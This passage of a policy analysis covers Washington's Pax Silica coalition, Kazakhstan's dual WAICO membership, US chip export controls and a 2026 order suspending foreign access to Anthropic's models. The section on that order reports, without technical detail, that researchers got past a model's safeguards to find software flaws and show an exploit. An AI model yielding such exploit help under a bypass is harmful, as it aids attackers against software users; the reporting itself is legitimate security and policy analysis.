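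In the rest of the Statement, signatories plan to do joint research on energy and minerals, ease the flow of venture capital across borders and encourage investment in data centres. They support trusted models, both open and closed, so the text does not rule out open-weight models as such. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", which might appeal to a country that makes cables or memory chips and wants to be a supplier as well as a customer.

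None of this is a demand for exclusivity. The State Department demands on its website that partners align their AI supply chains with American ones, but the Statement does not include that demand. Washington and a partner could therefore disagree in good faith about what the partner accepted in June.

The two texts are easy to confuse. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed both at the same ceremony, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). But Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, whereas the Statement is only symbolic, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

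### What members get

By the autumn of 2026, Pax Silica was clearly making diplomatic progress. Washington had held two summits, in December and June, and governments kept joining. Most of the material benefits were still plans. ITIF wrote in August that participants were still developing agreements, investment initiatives and supply-chain cooperation. MLex's *US announces new Pax Silica initiatives on tech supply chains* reported three new initiatives at the June summit, one of which was another declaration.

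Washington has announced some specific plans, including a shipping project called Pax Pass and, in February 2026, a "concierge" service to help partners buy American AI products. The concierge service can open quickly because it needs little more than staff. Pax Pass presumably requires ports and customs agencies to change how they work, which takes longer. Evidence that either plan works would have to come from completed purchases or faster shipments rather than from the announcements.

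The public money involved is modest. Early in 2026 the United States said it planned to put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals. Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion when Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, visited Shanghai in July, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). This comparison overstates China's advantage, because companies often announce more than they later spend and the American consortium hopes to attract other investors, but the gap is still large enough for a finance minister to notice.

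The largest project is a planned industrial zone of about 1,600 hectares for AI and advanced manufacturing at New Clark City in the Philippines. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine state agency responsible for the site, said that Washington had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Whichever account is right, the Philippines had signed the Declaration in April and was still negotiating the basic terms of its main benefit a month later.

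Other members are mostly still hoping for gains. The European Commission expects stronger supply chains, better coordination with allies and new opportunities for European business. These benefits may come, but a country that lost its place in the coalition in late 2026 would mainly have lost the chance of getting them.

### From "trust but verify" to a choice

At first the State Department presented Pax Silica as compatible with members' other partnerships. In December 2025 its spokesperson's office called the initiative "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune. In January 2026 Helberg rejected a "purity test" for partners and spoke of "trust but verify". The natural reading is that a country could deal with China as long as Washington could check that sensitive technology was safe.

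In its August draft letter, which demanded exclusivity, the State Department wrote that signing the Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and urged governments to "choose deliberately". This differs from "trust but verify", which focuses on how a partner behaves. A country could guard its data centres perfectly and still fail to meet the draft's terms because it had signed a treaty to join China's organisation.

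Helberg may not have had this case in mind in January, when WAICO was only a Chinese proposal and Kazakhstan had joined neither organisation. By August WAICO had a founding agreement, and Kazakhstan had signed up to both within three weeks. The draft was also an internal document, so it shows what officials were preparing to say, not a policy Washington had adopted. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that Kazakhstan probably did not expect the United States to draw a red line. He did not think joining both had been a mistake in itself.

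The draft letter's exclusivity demand applies to the Declaration, which roughly ten of the 35 addressees had not signed. For them, the letter would be a warning that joining later would require accepting exclusivity. It would also change the terms for existing members after they had signed.

The wording is also open to dispute, because it forbids only initiatives that are "duplicative" and whose expectations conflict with American ones. Kazakhstan could say that Pax Silica is about minerals, chips and investment, while WAICO is about training and international rules, so neither duplicates the other. WAICO arguably overlaps more with the AI Opportunity Statement, which at least deals with regulation, but the draft does not tie exclusivity to that text. American officials could answer that Pax Silica and WAICO are both trying to shape whose AI the world uses. In the passages Reuters quoted,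 the department did not say who would decide such a dispute, and it set no deadline for a country that already belonged to both.

Explaining the draft, an unnamed US official told Reuters it was hard to see how a country could be a credible "trusted partner" in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to promote a competing vision. This is an argument about loyalty, since the official did not claim that Kazakhstan had leaked anything or that WAICO required it to.

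The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) expresses some sympathy for Washington's position, because Pax Silica members are supposed to protect sensitive technology and not just attend meetings. But it argues that the real question is what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO, and whether this affects any particular Pax Silica project. That test would be much closer to what Helberg described in January, but it would take more work because somebody would have to examine each project.

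The State Department told Reuters that it would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". It also told Washington to stop sowing discord by urging countries to pick a side, according to Azattyq Asia. Kazakhstan's embassy did not respond to Reuters.

### What happened to the letter

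The draft that Reuters described on 14 August 2026 was undated and still open to change. A week later, The Times of Central Asia noted that the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position.

American officials may have raised the matter in person instead. Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana in late August and reportedly expressed concern about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The account is second-hand, from Azattyq Asia citing the news site Cronos.Asia, and Kazakhstan's answer is unknown. If it is accurate, Washington was already approaching countries one by one, as the results of the experiments on exclusive contracts would support.

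On 7 September, Azattyq Asia still described the letter as unsent. On 10 September, The Times of Central Asia found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received the demand or that Washington had formally required it to choose. Kazakhstan had not announced that it was reconsidering Pax Silica. On 13 September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Kazakhstan as a member of both coalitions.

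That is the latest firm evidence about the letter, and it does not show whether Washington sent, softened or dropped it later in the autumn. None of these reports mentions a country losing its place, and public lists of members from late 2026 still include Kazakhstan. Officials could have delivered the message privately, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that they dropped it. But an expulsion would be meant partly to warn the other members, which it could not do if it were secret.

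### How much exclusion would hurt

Taiwan's position suggests that a country can stay important to Washington without signing Pax Silica. Taiwan is an observer, and the Stimson Center judges that the United States could not secure the AI supply chain without its cooperation. The Netherlands declined to sign and also stayed important. Both have something Washington badly needs, though, and a country with little to offer could lose more by being left out.

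An excluded country would certainly lose its seat at the meetings and its place in the queue for joint projects. It might also lose some investors, who could take expulsion as a sign that American technology would be harder to get there in future. Exclusion would not by itself cancel contracts or bilateral agreements. It would not automatically stop chip sales either, because the US Commerce Department decides on export licences under American law, and the Declaration gives no one a right to them.

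The threat is therefore serious mainly if governments believe that Washington would restrict chips next. *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*, a bne IntelliNews article, describes an analysis that makes this point. AI chips need replacing every few years, so a country that depends on American ones has to keep buying them, and Washington could tighten export controls before the next purchase. The analysis cites G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States.

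An example with invented numbers shows how much this belief matters. Suppose a country values its place in Pax Silica at 0.5, membership of WAICO at 1, and continued access to American chips at 5. If staying in WAICO means losing only its place in Pax Silica, the country stays. If it thinks staying would also bring a probability p of losing the chips, it leaves once 0.5 + 5p is greater than 1, or when p is above 10 percent. A vague threat can therefore work even when the stated penalty is too small to change the country's decision by itself.

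Leaving an organisation is harder than not joining it. If quitting WAICO would also annoy Beijing, and that counts as a loss of 2, quitting is worthwhile only if 0.5 + 5p is greater than 3, so p has to be above 50 percent. By this logic, the draft letter would be better at discouraging new double memberships than at ending Kazakhstan's. The leak alone may have discouraged some, since any government thinking of joining WAICO after 14 August knew that Washington might object.

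Punishing Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States. According to the analysis described by bne IntelliNews, it could defeat the purpose of recruiting the country, because Kazakhstan's minerals are a major reason for American interest. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakh uranium made up 28 percent of deliveries to US civilian reactor operators in 2025, second only to Canada's. That trade took place before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, so it could presumably continue after an expulsion. But new mines and refineries need years of investment, and Washington would have more trouble directing their output to its partners after expelling Kazakhstan.

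The United States could avoid this choice by keeping the large coalition loose and putting stricter duties in smaller agreements. Kazakhstan could then remain in Pax Silica as a source of minerals, while Washington shared its most sensitive technology with fewer countries. The San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology may be a step in that direction.

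## Chip export controls as a way to steer other countries

Washington could cut Kazakhstan's supply of AI chips without expelling it from Pax Silica, because the Commerce Department licenses chip exports separately. Kazakhstan has long been on one of the lists of countries to which nobody may ship such chips without an American licence. If Washington wanted to punish Kazakhstan for joining WAICO, officials could leave the next licence application undecided.

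### How American law follows a chip abroad

Export controls usually apply at the border of the country that writes them, but American controls on advanced chips apply to the chip wherever it is sold. If Nvidia designs a processor in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a distributor in Singapore sells it to a data centre in Kazakhstan, the distributor needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office. This is true even though neither buyer nor seller is American and the chip may never have entered the United States.

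The Foreign Direct Product Rule is the legal basis for controlling chips made abroad. A company's lawyers first check whether the chip is powerful enough to be covered. BIS measures this mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The lawyers then check whether anyone used controlled American software, technology or equipment to design or make the chip, which is practically always the case for advanced chips. Last, they check the destination, the planned use, the buyer and the buyer's ultimate parent company. A licence requirement can cover the original shipment, a resale to another country, or a change of owner within one country.

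Washington expanded this reach gradually. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces it from 2020, when BIS applied the rule to any company that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. In 2024, BIS extended the rule to more chips and to chipmaking equipment.

The Singaporean distributor may be beyond the reach of American courts, but it still needs American suppliers. If BIS puts a foreign company on its Entity List, others need a licence to sell it American technology, and many suppliers stay away. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a May 2025 warning from BIS that it could list foreign companies for training AI models for Chinese customers, even if the companies had broken no American rule. The warning applied to models that might support weapons of mass destruction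 or military intelligence.

### What a licence gives Washington

The company shipping the chips normally applies for the licence. Officials review the application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. Either presumption largely determines the outcome, but case-by-case review leaves room to bargain.

The United States can then attach conditions to export licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an unusually full set in January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to screen its customers so that no barred user reaches the chips over the internet. The applicant has to list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies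 are. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each batch before it ships.

Some conditions on chip exports are unrelated to security. In August 2025, BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's older H20 chip and a comparable AMD chip, on the condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds.

Washington also needs to know whether buyers keep their promises. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. A third country that opens its data centres to American inspectors can therefore offer assurance that China does not.

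Finally, Washington can withdraw permission or impose a new requirement. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July in exchange for Beijing's agreement to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies.

Officials can also use the speed of export license approvals as leverage. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed staff to hurry approvals of H200 sales. Officials with that power can also delay applications without publicly explaining why.

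### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its final days, the Biden administration tried to turn this bargaining into a worldwide system through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners | No national cap |
| 2 | Most of the world | A national cap, with exceptions for approved data centres and small orders |
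| 3 | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the tier-two cap at 790 million TPP per country between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Orders of up to 1,700 H100 equivalents per buyer did not count towards the cap, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Buyers could get twice as many chips if their government reached an agreement with Washington, which would expect that government to bring its export controls and technology security closer to American ones.

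The big American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build in most tier-two countries, but only within limits that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. They had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and could put at most a quarter outside tier-one countries and at most 7 percent in any one tier-two country. A company with a million chips could therefore put no more than 70,000 of them in India, for example.

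Critics thought the rule would push tier-two countries towards China. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) pointed out that the cap limited most countries to a fraction of the computing power of a single top American company. BIS had written that buyers there could still develop "any AI models short of the frontier". A proud government might reasonably take that as permanent second-tier status. *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* (Bean) lists Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Poland and Portugal among the tier-two countries. Five of those six have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that such countries would stop trusting American supply and turn to China, as many had done when they bought Huawei's 5G equipment.

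In the short run the critics were probably wrong, because China had few AI chips to sell. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. A country that had used up its American quota could not have bought enough Chinese chips to make up the difference. But a government planning data centres for the 2030s would have had good reason to start learning a second system early, and in Clayton and colleagues' model that preparation later weakens the hegemon.

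The Trump administration sided with the critics. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS complained that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Despite the announced rescission, the rule stayed on the books until 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the old rule's worldwide scope for the Foreign Direct Product Rule on advanced chips, which matters a lot to third countries.

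### What replaced it

The new controls have no tiers or national caps. They mostly concern Chinese companies that use American chips outside China.

In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that exporters need a licence to supply these items to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is, so a Chinese firm could not get around the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example.

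A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them from somebody else. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese customer use them from Shenzhen.

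The November rule closes much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with Chinese parents. Rhodium Group puts an H100 at about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Large AI data centres hold tens of thousands of chips. Centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

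BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips would end up in China. Qualifying American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A large American cloud provider can equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. Whatever BIS intended, this steers those countries towards renting chips from American companies instead of owning them.

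Singapore is on the new list even though it is a founding signatory of Pax Silica. BIS seems to care more about where chips leak than about which countries have signed agreements. That is reasonable as security policy, but it makes Pax Silica membership look less valuable to other governments.

Buyers will also find the new system harder to predict than the old caps, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gets wide discretion over which of them need more safeguards, as Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*. The timing, just before a Trump-Xi meeting, won't have reassured them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, unusually, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Treasury also does much of Washington's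 economic bargaining with Beijing, so a data-centre owner in Johor might wonder whether the rule will survive the next round of talks.

### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a country giving up Chinese technology to get American chips. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to much of the Middle East. G42, an AI company chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser, had Huawei equipment in its data centres and a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". G42 sold its Chinese holdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, with security commitments to the American and Emirati governments.

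In May 2025 Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments announced an AI campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Press reports described a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the whole country to about 50,000 over three years, unless it reached an agreement with Washington. In return, the UAE promised to align its national security regulations further with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting. Saudi Arabia made similar plans through Humain, a new state-owned AI company, beginning with an order for 18,000 chips.

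The licences came much more slowly than the announcements.

| Recipient | Quantity | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the Emirates | 21,500 A100 equivalents | In place by November 2025 |
| Microsoft, in the Emirates | 60,400 more A100 equivalents | Licensed September 2025 |
| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Authorised November 2025 |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Authorised November 2025 |

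The rows are not comparable because the A100 dates from 2020, while the GB300 was among Nvidia's best products in 2025. American officials trusted Microsoft with chips in the Emirates well before they trusted G42. G42 waited six months after Trump's visit and then got only about a third of the chips that the reported agreement would have given it in one year, with strict security and reporting requirements.

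Approving chips in batches preserves Washington's leverage, because each new batch depends on how G42 handles the current one. If Washington had authorised all the chips at once, the Emirates could have started buying from Huawei again as soon as the last one arrived. The Emirates also has some leverage, because American companies have planned huge investments around its cheap energy and its money.

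In late 2026 the Gulf states still buy chips under licence. The November rule restored the older licence requirement for the country groups that include them, and the limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to their data centres. The Emirates has joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but neither step has exempted it. The table's totals are mostly ceilings from 2025, so they don't show how many chips G42 and Humain are running now.

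I would be wary of treating this as a model for other third countries.

Few of them can offer energy and investment on that scale, and a poorer country that dropped its Chinese suppliers might wait much longer for its first licence.

### The Huawei Ascend warning

The United States controls the supply of its chips through licences, and in May 2025 BIS also tried to make the main Chinese alternative legally risky to use. On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. It reworded the announcement within days (on 16 May, according to Akin Gump). The new version only alerts industry to "the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

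The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could forbid a Kazakh company to use a Chinese chip in Kazakhstan. As Akin Gump explains, BIS reasons that Chinese designers probably used American software, or that the factory used equipment based on American technology, so making the chip would have required a licence that Huawei probably did not have. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from dealing in an item when they know that somebody broke the rules to make or ship it. BIS presumes that this covers Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that the necessary licences exist, and it makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

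The rewording softened the announcement much more than the law. *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), published by the law firm Crowell & Moring three days after the change, still read the guidance as a prohibition for everyone, American or not. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and warned that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A bank with branches in New York and Shanghai could therefore break American law by financing an Ascend data centre, or Chinese law by refusing to.

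BIS would struggle to enforce the guidance against a ministry that buys a few hundred Ascend chips and has no American business. The guidance probably matters most to banks, telecoms companies and cloud providers, which have a lot to lose in the United States. Since these are also the companies most likely to build large data centres, a vague warning could still achieve much of what Washington wanted.

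### Chipmaking equipment and factories in China

By contrast, Washington demands that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which already make technology that China wants, stop selling some of it to China.

When BIS restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over the lost sales. Washington negotiated with both governments, and both introduced their own controls in 2023. Japan's covered 23 kinds of equipment. The Dutch controls covered some of ASML's less advanced lithography machines, since the company already wasn't selling its most advanced ones to China.

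In December 2024 BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more foreign-made equipment. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and a number of other countries, but not South Korea. Allies whose controls satisfied Washington could keep deciding their own companies' licences, while BIS would decide for the rest. Gaps remain even among the exempt countries, and the Congressional Research Service notes that allies' controls and licensing still differ from American ones.

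Some members of Congress want to make this bargain compulsory. The MATCH Act, as introduced in 2026, would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and apply US rules to companies from countries that missed it. The Dutch government would then have little to negotiate except whether the restrictions were imposed under Dutch or American rules.

South Korea is more exposed because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China. Their factories there had validated end-user status, which let them receive American equipment without individual licences. In September 2025 BIS revoked that status, effective at the end of the year. Washington then gave both companies a licence for 2026 only. Equipment shipments continued, but the companies now need new approval every year, so Seoul has to stay on good terms with Washington.

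Allies can also suffer from controls that have little to do with them. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a May 2026 forum of specialists, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argued that both powers have overused this kind of pressure. Each control invites retaliation, he wrote, and the damage spreads to private companies and allies. He thought American officials who wanted more such pressure were wrong to assume the United States could quickly end its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

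### Selling the H200 to China

While Washington was asking all this of its partners, it was loosening its controls on China. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s there, and the January 2026 rule set the terms. Besides the screening and testing, the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The US government takes 25 percent of the revenue, which it collects as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing.

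By mid-May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. If they all bought the maximum, Nvidia would need to have shipped 1.5 million H200s to American customers to stay within the limit. None of the companies had received any chips by then, so the limit had not been tested.

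Chinese restrictions on purchases were holding up the chip sales, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee described a split between Chinese security officials, who do not want the country to depend on American chips, and others who want to relieve a severe shortage of computing power. Beijing had already obstructed sales of the weaker H20 after Washington approved them in 2025, by opening a security investigation that amounted to an import ban (Cao and Ji, 2026, *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice*). In April 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said it was moving to Huawei's chips.

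In July Kessler told Congress that a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first real deliveries became public in August, when ByteDance and Tencent were reported to have received about 10,000 H200s each, out of a US-approved maximum that had risen to 100,000 (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026, carrying a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was now issuing its own import licences.

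Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect Chinese chipmakers. But the United States still applies a presumption of denial to exports to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Hong Kong meets both governments' requirements because it counts as part of China under American export controls but is outside the mainland's customs border. Chinese regulators have told companies that they may ship the chips there.

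### What the sales do to demands on partners

A Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia gains them. Washington's best answer is that China would have to keep replacing its H200s, whereas a lithography machine can help it make its own chips for a decade or more. Selling the chips and withholding the machines would therefore keep China dependent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argues that cutting China off speeds up its search for alternatives. The policy is coherent, but the Netherlands still loses machine sales under it, while the United States earns 25 percent on the chip sales.

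The policy is harder to explain to Malaysia. Washington has cleared Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s for use in China, yet a Malaysian data centre needs a licence for its chips if it wants to rent Tencent the computing power of more than about 760 H100s. American inspectors can surely visit chips in Malaysia more easily than chips in Shenzhen, and a Malaysian operator could cut Tencent off if Washington asked. If the aim is to limit Chinese access to computing power, Malaysia seems to be the wrong place for the stricter rule. BIS could reply that the H200 licences come with screening and laboratory tests that unlicensed rentals lacked, but that is a reason to apply the same conditions in Malaysia.

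The sales have not removed the reward for aligning with Washington. G42 and Humain have permission to buy GB300s, which are a generation ahead of the H200, and in May 2026 Washington still barred that generation from China. A third country that wants the best chips still has to satisfy American officials. Most third countries also could not turn American chips away as Beijing did, because they have no domestic chipmaker comparable to Huawei.

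The controls are more likely to damage trust. Washington has traded access to chip-design software for magnets and taken a share of the revenue from chips it once called too dangerous to sell. Partners may conclude that their own access is also negotiable, in talks they do not attend. In the worked example, that belief raises r, the risk of an American cut-off, and makes a Chinese partnership worth keeping as insurance. Clayton and colleagues recommend credible self-restraint, which here might mean multi-year licences and published grounds for revoking them. Washington has done the opposite with Samsung and SK Hynix, replacing an open-ended permission with one that expires every December.

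## Cutting off foreign access to frontier models

A developer can cut off access to an online AI model in an evening. Two of the world's strongest models became unavailable on 12 June 2026, after the US Commerce Department ordered their developer, Anthropic, to keep foreigners from using them. By contrast, if Washington stopped licensing chips for the Emirates, the Nvidia processors already in Abu Dhabi would keep running for years.

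### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software against attack.

The order reached Anthropic late on Friday afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.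 It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, recounted the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work.

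Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor, and that recalling models on such grounds across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It later tested other models on the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the weaker models that could also find them. If that is right, the order denied German and Japanese users an ability they could still get from a Chinese model. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not everything an attacker might do with Fable 5.

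On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. More than 100 companies and institutions got access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because Washington knew who would be using it.

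Four days later, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside computing power for joint research.

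### A security order that hit allies too

The order was not an attempt to make countries choose sides. A government can satisfy an exclusivity demand by taking a specific step, such as leaving WAICO. But no government could have regained its citizens' access by changing its policy on China, because the order applied to British and Russian nationals alike. Britain was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and its AI security institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

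Critics who doubted the security explanation mostly suspected a domestic dispute, which would also mean that other countries were not the intended target. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that this had led some people to speculate that the government was singling the company out.

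The timing was still awkward, because the order was in force on 25 June, when 35 countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington. Kazakhstan's minister committed to trusted American AI while he and all other Kazakh citizens were legally barred from using the newest American model. In the worked example, the episode raised r, the risk of an American cut-off, for every partner, including those that had done everything Washington asked. For a government deciding whether to drop Chinese technology, that added risk may matter more than the motive for the order.

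### How using a model became an export

American law has long treated some transfers of knowledge as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a foreign colleague, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country, even though nothing crosses a border. Commerce's June order extended this idea to people who only type questions into a model and read the answers.

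It did so through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. They take effect at once, with no public consultation.

Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that Mythos 5's reported abilities gave some factual basis for the concern about military-intelligence users. But a rule about those users is an odd basis for a ban that also covers Canadian programmers, and the firm knew of no precedent for applying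 it to all foreigners.

The lawyers also saw no precedent for treating the model itself as the controlled item. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Fable 5's users never receive the weights. A customer in Lyon sends a question to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and send back text. BIS had long held that such remote use was not an export, and its opinions to that effect were still on its website in June.

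*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, called the government's reading "a considerable stretch". A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes that version.

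Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, although he wrote before the letter became public. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore be an export, even if access to the model is not. This seems to me the government's strongest argument, but it supports blocking only dangerous answers, not the whole model. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

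### No ruling and no new law

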